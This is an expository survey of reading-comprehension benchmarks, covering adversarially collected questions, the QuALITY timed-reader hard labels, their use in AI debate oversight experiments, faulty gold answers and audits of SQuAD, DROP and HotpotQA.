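Telling workers to fool BERT, and paying them for it, lowered BERT's score by only about 4 points. Keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered the score by another 28 points. The 4-point drop may be an overestimate, because the researchers took more questions from passages on which the adversarial group had done well. The ELECTRA experiment gave a similar result, with scores of 60.9 on ordinary questions, 57.8 on all questions written to fool the model, and 10.8 on only those that did.

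So most of the difficulty came from selection, at least when writers had a 15-cent bonus and a few minutes per passage. The selected questions were also hard for RoBERTa, which played no part in choosing them, but its score dropped less. It scored 18 points lower on them than on ordinary questions when trained on the random adversarial sample, and 24 points lower when trained on ordinary questions.

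As training data, the adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial questions. RoBERTa scored 32.2 F1 on Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa set after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 23.4 after training on ordinary ones. But on nine of 12 existing benchmarks, most of the 12 ordinary, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones. On SQuAD, it scored 72.5 with ordinary training questions, 69.3 with the random adversarial sample and 60.6 with the questions that had fooled it.

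DROP was an exception, which makes sense because Dua and colleagues collected it adversarially. RoBERTa scored 51.2 on DROP after training on the random adversarial sample, compared with 38.9 after training on ordinary questions.

These results mostly agree with those of Bartolo and colleagues, though they look less favourable. Bartolo and colleagues found almost no loss on SQuAD when the target model was BiDAF, but a loss of 7 to 8 points when it was BERT. Kaushik and colleagues used only BERT and ELECTRA, both strong models at the time.

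### Hard in general, or hard for one model?

Bowman and Dahl (2021) raise a deeper objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argue that selecting examples that one model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark, and that it can reward other models for being different from that model rather than better.

Suppose the target model misses 100 of 1,000 questions, and the researchers keep only those 100 as an adversarial benchmark. Model B also misses 100 of the original questions, but the target missed only 40 of those. Model C misses just 50, all of which the target also missed. C scores higher than B on the original questions (95% to 90%) but lower on the adversarial benchmark (50% to 60%), because 60 of B's 100 mistakes are on questions that the researchers deleted.

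Bowman and Dahl also point out that the method leaves out skills the target model has already mastered, even if they are essential to the task. Kaushik and colleagues' data supports this. In the BERT experiment, questions beginning with "when" made up 13% of the ordinary set, 9% of the random adversarial sample and 4% of the questions that fooled BERT. Questions about dates fell by a similar proportion in the ELECTRA experiment. A later model that was bad at dates would lose few points on either adversarial set.

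The evidence that writers concentrate on numerical questions is weaker. In the BERT experiment, 7 of 100 sampled ordinary questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of 100 adversarial questions sampled at random and 11 of 100 that fooled BERT. With ELECTRA, the figures were 10, 9 and 8, so there was no increase. Sugawara and colleagues found more numerical questions under their adversarial rule, but Bartolo and colleagues found a wider range of question types. The types of question writers choose probably depend on the target model's weaknesses and how quickly writers discover them. A few of Kaushik and colleagues' workers wrote puzzles about the numbers in the passage despite instructions not to, and the validators removed most of these.

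Adversarial questions can also be unfair to the target model. In Bartolo and colleagues' results, RoBERTa led BERT by 7.6 points on questions written to fool BERT, but BERT led by 2.2 points on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Someone who saw only one set of results would draw the wrong conclusion about how the two models compare.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 target models, far more than would be practical to test with human writers. They filtered four existing benchmarks, including Cosmos QA and the inference dataset MNLI. Their program trained many simple classifiers on a target model's internal representations of the questions, deleted the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few questions qualified for deletion.

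Stronger target models generally produced harder sets for all 18 models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target (random guessing would score 33%). The filtered scores were so close together that the models' ranking changed from one target to the next. The rankings were more stable on Cosmos QA, where the filter had less effect, but they still varied. A model dropped several places when the researchers filtered with the same underlying model, unless it was one of the weakest and already ranked at the bottom.

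Filtering also kept more of the items on which human annotators disagreed, and this became worse with stronger targets. Some of these items may be hard but clear. But a simple calculation suggests why faulty ones build up. Suppose a fraction e of the questions have a wrong gold answer and the target always "fails" those, while it answers a fraction p of the sound questions correctly. Then:

faulty share of the kept questions = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

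If 5% of the questions are faulty and the target model answers 60% of the sound ones, about 12% of the kept questions are faulty. That share rises to 51% if the model answers 95% of the sound ones. Validation can reduce it, but has to become stricter as models improve. The rise in the share of unmatched answers from 12% to 17% in Bartolo and colleagues' sets fits this explanation, though harder questions would have the same effect.

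Phang and colleagues are more cautious about questions that people write against a model. They found that Adversarial NLI and Bartolo and colleagues' sets were harder for all models, with signs that the target model's scores fell more than the others'. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two parts of Adversarial NLI written to fool it. But only two of their 18 models had served as targets for human writers, too few for a firm conclusion.

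### Using several models, and checking against people

One response is to have writers try to fool a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues and Phang and colleagues both found that this makes questions harder for other models. But it doesn't remove the unfairness, and it makes faulty questions a bigger problem.

Using several target models should help more, because one model's quirks matter less when a question has to fool several different models. Bartolo and colleagues recommend it because their retrained models answered some questions that the original models had missed. Phang and colleagues agree that it might make the rankings fairer, but expect it to keep just as many disputed items. As an easier step, they advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a benchmark's difficulty by the target model's score.

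Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary benchmarks, with better validation and more questions, and hold occasional adversarial competitions. These would compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each of several systems gets wrong. Bartolo and colleagues' success rates of 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% are a rough example. They rank the three models in the same order as SQuAD did, and because writers targeted all three, the comparison isn't biased against a single target.

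Another approach is to require evidence that people can answer the questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore. They collect answers from people and models and fit the item response theory formula without the guessing parameter. For each question, they then calculate:

AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discrimination)

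- The margin is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above the average of the person's or model's own group.
- The disagreement is how much the probability of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people. It is meant to penalise ambiguous questions.
- The discrimination, from 0 to 1, is how well the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

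If skilled people have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and skilled models have a 60% chance, the margin is 0.20. With a disagreement of 0.10 and a discrimination of 0.90, AdvScore is about 0.35. If models do better than people, the score is negative, even if both groups' accuracy is low. A question with a wrong gold answer should get a low score, because skilled people will miss it too.

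Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four adversarial benchmarks, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. None of the benchmarks tests reading comprehension. AdvQA and TrickMe consist of trivia questions, Bamboogle of general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer, and FM2 of claims to check.

| Benchmark | Margin | Disagreement | Discrimination | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
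| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

AdvQA's first place is not surprising, because the researchers created the benchmark themselves and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. They had found that crowd workers often wrote ambiguous questions, so they recruited expert trivia writers and editors instead. The writers produced 399 questions, of which 182 remained after editing and a live competition between people and models. Although the writers had been trying to fool fairly weak models, their questions still favoured people over the models of 2024.

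The penalty for disagreement makes little difference in practice, since even Bamboogle's value of 0.11 changes its score by only about a tenth. The choice of people matters much more. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person said they had no idea, while GPT-4 named James Cameron. This gap in knowledge would matter less in a reading test, where the passage usually supplies the facts, but careless or hurried readers could still make a reading benchmark look less adversarial than it is.

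### How adversarial questions age

Questions written to fool a weak model can become easy quickly. In the same year the three adversarial sets appeared, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of them plus SQuAD. It scored 74.1 on the questions written to fool BiDAF, 4.4 points below people, and 52.7 on those written to fool RoBERTa, 21 points below people.

Sung and colleagues tracked their four benchmarks over a longer period by adding each year's new models to the AdvScore calculation. TrickMe had the highest AdvScore with the models of 2020, then declined sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA declined least, but it is the newest of the four. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar change in paraphrase detection, where the Llama 3 models no longer had trouble with the adversarial benchmark PAWS.

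Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and now answer most DROP questions correctly, so older adversarial questions are unlikely to be very difficult for the leading models of 2026. Based on the calculation above, faulty questions will probably make up a growing share of the questions that models still miss.

Researchers still filter for questions that models, usually current ones, get wrong, as in LongBench v2 and Xpertbench. This guarantees low scores at first, so a benchmark's initial scores are weak evidence of how hard its tasks would have been without the filter.

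## Can readers under time pressure identify the hard questions?

Pang and colleagues used people rather than a model to identify the hard questions in QuALITY, their benchmark of long articles. They called a question hard if most readers with 45 seconds got it wrong but readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer. Using people avoided the risk that the hard questions would mainly reflect one model's weaknesses. Models of the time also did so badly on long texts that writers would have learned little from fooling one, and writers can judge what another person will find hard more easily than what a model will.

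QuALITY's timed test didn't remove any questions, so researchers can compare scores on the easy and hard ones. In LongBench v2, reviewers could send a question back to its writer after a timed review.

### From article to accepted question

Most QuALITY articles are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, and most of the rest come from *Slate*. The researchers advertised for writers on the freelancing site Upwork and received 169 applications. They paid 37 applicants to write ten trial questions and hired 22 of them.

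These expert writers produced ten four-option questions per article over three rounds. Their instructions were to write questions that draw on the whole text, with suggested themes such as characters' motives or what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Crowd workers then tested the questions. To qualify, they had to pass a reading test, which 45 of 148 did.

The timed test had three steps:

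1. The worker read the question and the four options, without the article and with no time limit.
2. The worker pressed a button and saw the article for 40 seconds, which was enough to skim it or search for a keyword.
3. The article disappeared, and the worker had 5 more seconds to choose an option. No answer counted as a wrong answer.

Five workers attempted each question with 40 seconds to read the article. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 170 words in that time, or less than 4% of a typical 5,000-word article. To check that workers were trying, the researchers made one question in ten easy to answer quickly, for example by asking who said a particular quotation. Workers got 83.8% of these right.

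In the untimed test, workers read the whole article and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Three workers answered each training question and five answered each development or test question. They also judged whether the question was clear, how much of the text they needed to answer it and which distractor was best. The gold answer was the majority choice of these workers and the writer. The researchers kept a question if it had a majority answer and most of the workers found it clear.

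After each round, writers saw the results of both tests and received their bonuses for hard questions. The whole process cost $9.10 per question, including the cost of discarded questions. Only about $1.80 of this went to the timed readers, before platform fees.

### The first results

The researchers kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%), and 49.9% of those were hard. Hard questions made up 55% of the questions for the Gutenberg stories and 40% for *Slate*.

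To estimate human accuracy, three new workers answered each of 367 questions without a time limit. Their majority vote was correct on 93.5% of the questions, including 97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones.

Most models in 2021 couldn't process a whole article, so the researchers gave them excerpts of about 300 words that resembled the question. The best model, a version of DeBERTa trained on RACE and then on QuALITY, scored 55.4% overall. The best score on the hard questions was 46.7%, from the same model using a different method of choosing excerpts.

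The model version that scored 55.4% overall got 46.1% of the hard questions right and, calculating from the published figures, 64.4% of the easy ones. Accuracy was 8 points lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones for people and 18 points lower for the model, so the gap between them grew from about 33 points to 43. The timed test therefore picked out questions that were especially hard for the model, not just questions that confuse everyone.

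### Does a question that defeats skimming need the whole text?

Pang and colleagues reasoned that a question doesn't require broad understanding if someone can answer it by skimming. That is sensible, but a question that skimmers get wrong may not require broad understanding either. They might fail because the key sentence uses different words from the question, a distractor is tempting, or there isn't enough time to think.

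One hard question asks how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. Searching for "Chevrolet" would probably lead to the right part of the article. The reader still has to work out that Sara regrets reacting before watching the whole advertisement, and may run out of time.

The untimed workers' judgments of how much text a question needs differ only slightly between the two groups:

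| Amount of text needed | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 26.1% | 18.7% |
| A long paragraph or two | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| At least a third of the article | 21.7% | 26.1% |

Even for the hard questions, workers said in nearly three quarters of their judgments that less than a third of the article was enough. They often disagreed about this (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.12). Such disagreement tends to hide real differences, so the difference between easy and hard questions may be larger than the table suggests.

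The easy and hard questions were also similar in kind. There were 832 easy "why" questions and 825 hard ones. In a hand-labelled sample of 500 questions, 30% of the hard questions and 25% of the easy ones required interpretation.

Pang and colleagues give more evidence that the questions require the whole article. They chose excerpts by searching for text similar to the correct answer, which should find the relevant part if there is one. Even with these excerpts, the best model scored 78.3% on the development questions, 15 points below people.

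This test has a flaw, because an excerpt chosen to match the correct option is also a clue to that option. The 78.3% came from a small version of RoBERTa trained on excerpts chosen this way. The same model scored only 53.4% on them after training on RACE alone, so much of the higher score probably came from learning to use the clue. The remaining 15 points could also reflect how poorly 2021 models read, rather than missing text.

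In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) used a stronger model, GPT-4o, which gives a better test. They gave it different amounts of each article, choosing the parts most similar to the question and keeping them in their original order. They measured these amounts in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

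| Text given to GPT-4o | Accuracy on development questions |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 74.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 81.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 86.4% |
| Whole article (about 5,800 tokens) | 91.2% |

With about a third of the article, GPT-4o came within 5 points of its score on the whole text. Some of its correct answers were surely guesses, so these figures overstate how many questions can be answered from a short excerpt. But the search sometimes misses the relevant paragraph, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the question needed the whole article. The results fit the workers' judgments fairly well. Most QuALITY questions need more than a sentence or two, but few seem to need the whole article.

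### Why hard questions are harder to guess

DeBERTa's scores without the article suggest another reason why some questions are hard. Given only the question and options, it scored 43.3% overall, with 48.2% on the easy questions and 38.2% on the hard ones. That 10-point difference can't depend on where the evidence is in the text, and it is more than half of the 18-point difference with excerpts.

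The likely explanation is that timed readers guess too. A reader whose search fails will usually pick the most plausible option. If that option is correct, most timed readers get the question right and it counts as easy, so the hard group has a larger share of questions whose most plausible option is wrong. This helps a benchmark by removing some of the reward for guessing, but it has nothing to do with reading a long text.

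Excerpts from the article raised DeBERTa's score by 16 points on the easy questions and 8 on the hard ones, so the evidence for the hard questions was also more difficult to find or use.

### Five readers and a moving standard

Five readers are too few to classify every question reliably. If p is the share of all timed readers who would answer a question correctly, the chance that at most two of five do so is:

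chance of a "hard" label = (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³

A question that 60% of timed readers would answer correctly has a 32% chance of being classified as hard. If readers guess at random, each with a 25% chance of being right, the question has a 10% chance of being classified as easy. These errors make the easy and hard groups more alike, so a test with more readers would probably show a larger difference in model scores between them.

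The timed readers also improved with practice, getting 39.5% of the writers' questions right in the first round and 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues attribute this to better search strategies. If all questions were equally difficult, this improvement alone would cut the share labelled hard from 69% to 35%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the actual effect was probably smaller. Still, some questions that counted as hard in the first round would have counted as easy in the last.

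A similar problem arises in adversarial collection, where the label depends on which model the writers have to fool. Researchers could reduce the problem for human readers by waiting until the end and showing the same readers a mix of questions from every round, but the writers would then get feedback too late to use it.

### Models that read the whole article at once

The available scores suggest that the QuALITY questions people tend to miss under a 45-second limit are also harder for models, at least for models up to early 2024. The two might have had little connection, because a current model can process a whole article at once and doesn't need to skim.

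The table below uses results from Pang and colleagues, the public leaderboard they maintain, and *DTCRS* (2026), which describes a system that builds summaries of a text and searches them. *RAPTOR* (2024) describes an earlier system of the same kind. The scores on easy questions, except those for people, are calculated from the overall and hard scores.

| Reader | What it read | Easy | Hard | Difference |
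|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Question and options only | 48.2% | 38.2% | 10.0 |
| DeBERTa | Excerpts | 64.4% | 46.1% | 18.3 |
| GPT-4 with RAPTOR | Excerpts and summaries | 88.8% | 76.2% | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini with DTCRS | Excerpts and summaries | 86.1% | 62.9% | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Whole article | 84.7% | 64.3% | 20.4 |
| People | Whole article | 97.0% | 89.1% | 7.9 |

GPT-3.5 could read the whole article, yet it got 36% of the hard questions wrong, compared with 15% of the easy ones. If the hard questions were difficult only because readers who skim miss the evidence, a model with the full text should have had much less trouble with them.

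The amount of text a question needs also affects models that have the whole article, but it can't explain much of this difference. In *PEARL*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted questions by how much of the article untimed workers judged they needed, instead of by the timed test. They gave GPT-4 the full article and had it answer in its own words, then match its answer to one of the options. It scored 79.1% on questions that needed less than a third of the article and 64.3% on those that needed more, a drop of about 15 points.

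But the share of judgments that a question needed at least a third of the article was only 4.4 percentage points higher for hard questions than for easy ones. A 15-point drop on an extra 4.4% of questions lowers the average by less than 1 point, while GPT-3.5's difference between easy and hard questions is 20 points. The estimate is rough because the models and answer formats differ and the judgments are noisy. Even if the true difference in text needed were several times larger, it would explain only a few points. Tempting distractors and subtle inferences are more likely causes, since both trouble even a reader who has seen the whole text.

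*SAGE* (2025), a paper on another retrieval system, suggests that some hard questions require reading everything and ruling out options one by one. This is probably true of questions that ask which option does not fit, but these made up only 13 of the 251 hard questions in the hand-labelled sample.

Nobody seems to have published separate easy and hard scores for a stronger model that reads the whole article, but GPT-4o's overall score limits how far apart the two could be. GPT-4o got 8.8% of the development questions wrong, and about half of the development questions are hard. If every mistake was on a hard question, it scored about 83% on the hard questions and 100% on the easy ones, a difference of 17 points. If its error rate instead rose from easy to hard questions by the same factor as GPT-3.5's, it scored about 88% on the hard questions and 95% on the easy ones. The hard label may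 therefore still predict which questions a strong model gets wrong, though such a model makes few mistakes.

Later papers sometimes describe the hard questions inaccurately. *RAPTOR* calls them questions that people took unusually long to answer correctly. The label means only that most of five readers failed to answer correctly within 45 seconds, so a question that takes two minutes counts the same as one that takes an hour.

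### Why experiments on AI debate use QuALITY

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. To test debate, researchers need questions that have reliable answers but that the judge can't answer alone. They can easily set this up with QuALITY by letting the debaters read the article and showing the judge only their arguments and a few quotations.

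Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard questions about the science fiction stories because general knowledge helps little with invented events. In 91% of their debates, the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each of the two answers. The untimed workers had also marked the best distractor for each question, which gave one debater a plausible false answer to defend.

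The timed test was another reason to use these questions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which studied people working with an AI assistant, cites it as evidence that one or two keyword searches won't answer them. Michael and colleagues used the test but also left out questions that the untimed workers had rated as needing only a sentence or two of the text, because a debater could settle those with a single quotation.

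Their human judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of the time when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. Simpler forms of debate had not helped people answer hard reading questions in two earlier studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022).

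*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) kept the hidden article but used language models as debaters. The weakness of this design is that the debaters have more information than the judge but not necessarily more ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak judge model directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that the gap between debaters and judge should ideally also include abilities such as reasoning and creativity, which hiding an article can't reproduce.

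## How much of the measured difficulty is wrong or ambiguous answers?

A question that most readers and models miss may be hard, or its gold answer may be wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from two well-known reading tests. In one, a passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the gold answer is yes. In the other, a question about what changes an object's motion counts "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong.

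### How a faulty gold answer imitates difficulty

A reader's score on a benchmark with some wrong gold answers is:

score = (1 − e) × s + e × m

- e is the share of questions whose gold answer is wrong.
- s is the share of the sound questions that the reader gets right.
- m is the share of the faulty questions on which the reader happens to give the wrong gold answer.

If 6% of gold answers are wrong, a reader who answers every question correctly scores 94%, and the score alone doesn't show whether the missing 6 points come from wrong gold answers or hard questions.

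Faulty answers can also hide the difference between two strong models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 60 of which have faulty answers. Model A gets 99% of the 940 sound questions right and model B gets 97%, which gives them 931 and 912 correct answers. If A matches the wrong gold answer on 15 of the faulty questions and B on 35, A scores 946 and B scores 947, even though B made about three times as many mistakes on the sound questions.

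Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the maths benchmark GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions are invalid. After correction, it rose to second place.

As with adversarial collection, the same faults matter much less when models are weak, because most of a weak model's errors are real mistakes.

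The 94% isn't a strict ceiling, because a model can learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of a benchmark for sorting scanned documents, makes this point. It found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, so a model that scores 98.8% must be reproducing most of those errors.

Something similar may have happened on RACE, the collection of English exams. Berzak and colleagues estimated that a perfect reader would score 88.8%. Declerck and colleagues report that the best system scored almost 20 points above the human baseline. If that baseline is the crowd workers' 73.3%, the system scored above 90%. It may have learned which of two defensible options exam writers prefer, or the 88.8% estimate may be a little low.

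### Ways to settle the gold answer

The cheapest way to decide the correct answer is to accept the question writer's own. The writer knows what they meant to ask, but no one else checks for mistakes or other interpretations.

A majority vote catches many slips. The table assumes that annotators work independently and that each question has only two likely answers. It shows how often the vote gives the right one:

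| Chance that one annotator is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Voting works well for correcting careless errors. But if most people choose the same distractor, as in the last row, adding annotators makes a wrong gold answer more likely. Questions like this are often the ones most needed in a difficult benchmark.

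Voting also works poorly for span answers, because people who agree on the answer may mark different words, as they did in the Natural Questions example about blood leaving the heart. NewsQA dealt with this by asking other workers to choose among the candidate answers or reject them all. This settles the wording, but a worker who sees a plausible candidate may not search the article for a better one.

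SQuAD scores each prediction by its best match among several gold answers. This allows for differences in wording, but it also gives credit for matching any annotator's mistake. If each of three annotators is wrong 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of questions will have at least one wrong answer on the accepted list.

### The cost of removing questions

Researchers can instead drop the questions on which people disagree. How much this costs depends on how often validators miss questions that are hard but sound. In this hypothetical example, three validators answer each of 1,000 questions:

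| | Faulty | Hard but sound | Easy and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 60 | 240 | 700 |
| Chance that a validator gives the gold answer | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| Questions kept if at least two validators give it | 30 | 215 | 699 |
| Questions kept if all three give it | 8 | 123 | 659 |

The strict rule removes nearly all the faulty questions, but also about half of the hard ones. Only a quarter of the questions it discards are faulty. The looser rule keeps 90% of the hard questions, along with half of the faulty ones.

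In practice, researchers can't tell from the votes alone which column a question belongs in, as with the disputed questions in the 2021 trial.

Removing flawed questions can change which model looks best. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in which removing badly written questions changed the models' ranking more than removing questions at random did. But the remaining questions may cover different subjects or be easier, so the new ranking isn't necessarily the right one. Repairing each flawed question and testing every model on both versions would be a fairer comparison.

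Language models can introduce new flaws when they repair questions. In the same audit, language models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

A better way to separate hard questions from faulty ones is to check which models answer them correctly. A question that only the strongest models get right is probably hard, but if the weakest models are marked right and the strongest wrong, the gold answer is suspect. Truong and colleagues measured this with statistics such as the correlation between models' results on one question and their total scores. If a test measures a single ability, that correlation should be positive for every sound question.

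Researchers used statistics on models' answers to flag questions in nine benchmarks for experts to check. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. The method can't flag a faulty question that every model misses, because there is then no pattern to find. It can also flag sound questions if a benchmark tests several unrelated skills. Still, it gives researchers a reason to inspect a question before discarding it, which disagreement among three validators doesn't really do.

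### Who provides the human score?

Faulty gold answers lower human scores too, so a human baseline is partly a measure of the benchmark's quality. It also depends on who answers, how much time they get and how researchers combine their answers. SQuAD's two versions used quite different procedures:

| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested time per question | 24 seconds | 1 minute |
| Hourly pay | $9 | $10.50 |
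| Human answer | One worker's answer | Majority vote of 4.8 workers on average |
| Human exact match | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| Human F1 | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Best system's lead in exact match, as of 2023 | 8.3 points | 4.1 points |

Declerck and colleagues argue that the SQuAD 1.1 procedure underestimates human performance, as do Rajpurkar and colleagues in the SQuAD 2.0 paper. The procedure counts a single worker's haste or odd choice of words as a human error. It also compares that worker's answer only with the other workers' answers, while a model's answer can match any worker's, including the one used as the human answer.

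The higher exact match on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't show how much voting helped, because the questions changed too. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, and on these a reader gets full marks on both exact match and F1 for declining to answer, and zero on both for any other response. This brings the two scores closer together whatever the voting rule.

Voting can make people look more accurate than most of them are individually. In the earlier table, five people who are each right 80% of the time reach 94% as a group. That is a reasonable estimate of what careful people could achieve, but it overstates how well a typical reader does. Beating "human performance" therefore means different things on the two SQuAD benchmarks, because the model was compared with one hurried worker on SQuAD 1.1 and with the combined vote of a few workers on SQuAD 2.0.

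The review found similar inconsistencies in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. Systems had beaten people on six of them. For BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about passages, the human score of 89.0% came from only 100 questions. Its margin of error is about 6 points, so the best listed system, at 92.4%, may be no better than people. On MultiRC, people scored 81.8 and the best system 89.6, but this is also the test whose answer key marked "The object's mass" as wrong.

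Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE reading test to $23.75 on several other tasks, and some researchers didn't report it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores. That is plausible, but the tasks differed too much to show it. The evidence is better that human scores depend on who takes the test. On the same RACE questions, Berzak and colleagues' university students scored about 10 points higher than their crowd workers. That difference is large enough to determine whether many models count as better than people.

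The review concludes that there is no real evidence that models surpass people on these tests, or that people are still ahead. It recommends properly training and paying the people tested, and publishing each person's answers so that others can calculate both individual and group scores. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, still describe the performance of BERT and similar models on SQuAD as superhuman, which is true only in the sense that these models beat the published human baselines.

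### Audits of reading benchmarks

The most thorough recent audit is *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025). They checked samples from 15 benchmarks, including 250 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs.

They gave each question to several models and inspected it by hand if at least one model got it wrong. They corrected wrong gold answers, listed other acceptable answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly written. They then compared models on the original and cleaned samples. The percentages below are calculated from their counts:

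| | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a wrong gold answer | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Questions removed as badly written or ambiguous | 26.4% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| Total with a problem | 28.8% | 36.0% | 18.8% |
| Average model accuracy, original sample | 89.4% | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| Average model accuracy, cleaned sample | 98.8% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Share of model errors due to the benchmark | 91% | 82% | 77% |

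The original scoring already used GPT-4o to accept answers that mean the same thing, such as "five" for "5", so strict scoring of wording can't explain much of the improvement.

Some of the wrong answers are plain mistakes. In one DROP passage, a battle ends on September 29 and three men are executed on October 10. The gold answer for the number of days between the two events is 12, but the correct answer is 11. One HotpotQA question asks which river a large African bovine bathes in, and the gold answer is "Buffalo".

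Only 4 of the 90 problem questions in SQuAD 2.0 had a wrong gold answer. The researchers removed the other 86, which vary a lot. "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" is nonsense, which a crowd worker produced by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question. "What did the Edict do for Huguenots in France?" is a sensible question about its passage, but the researchers removed it because nobody could list all the good answers. A careful human judge could probably have scored answers to it.

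It would therefore be misleading to say that 36% of SQuAD 2.0's gold answers are wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a much narrower definition of an error when they found a 7% error rate among the unanswerable questions. Removing the 90 problem questions from the SQuAD 2.0 sample eliminated about 46 errors per model, so a typical model had matched the gold answer on roughly half of them. This suggests that many of those gold answers were acceptable.

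The audit may have missed some faults, because the inspectors didn't check questions where every model gave the benchmark's answer. An ambiguous question therefore stayed in the benchmark if all the models read it the same way as its writer. But the inspectors also started from models' failures and looked for reasons to accept the models' answers, which may have made them more willing to blame the question. Their decisions on high-school maths matched an independent audit on 99 of 100 shared questions, but they report no such check for reading, where ambiguity is harder to judge.

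Other audits that start from failures have the same limitation. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system confidently got wrong. The paper calls this efficient but says that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured". It also left about 95 disputed questions unchanged because nobody could prove the gold answer wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that selecting images that models fail on raises the share of label errors in image benchmarks, as one would expect from the arithmetic of adversarial collection.

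The share of errors due to the benchmark depends heavily on the system. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) examines 100 mistakes by a method that predicts whether a passage answers a question, half on SQuAD and half on Natural Questions. It attributes 26% of them to annotation errors and 53% to the method itself. The 26% is far below the 82% for SQuAD 2.0 in the larger audit, partly because a simple method makes more mistakes of its own and partly because the paper counts several kinds of unclear question separately.

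Cleaning a benchmark can also reveal real weaknesses that its faults had hidden. In one DROP question, the task is to say which of two events happened second. Several models correctly identified the first event but then gave it as their answer. Vendrow and colleagues wrote 50 similar questions and tested each with the events in both orders. Three models got more than 85% wrong, whereas guessing would get half wrong. The median error rate on the cleaned DROP sample was under 3%, so an average score would hardly have shown the problem.

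### The latest scores

Developers now rarely report scores on older tests such as SQuAD because they consider those tests solved. As of May 2024, the top entry on Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard was a system from June 2021, which scored 90.9 exact match and 93.2 F1.

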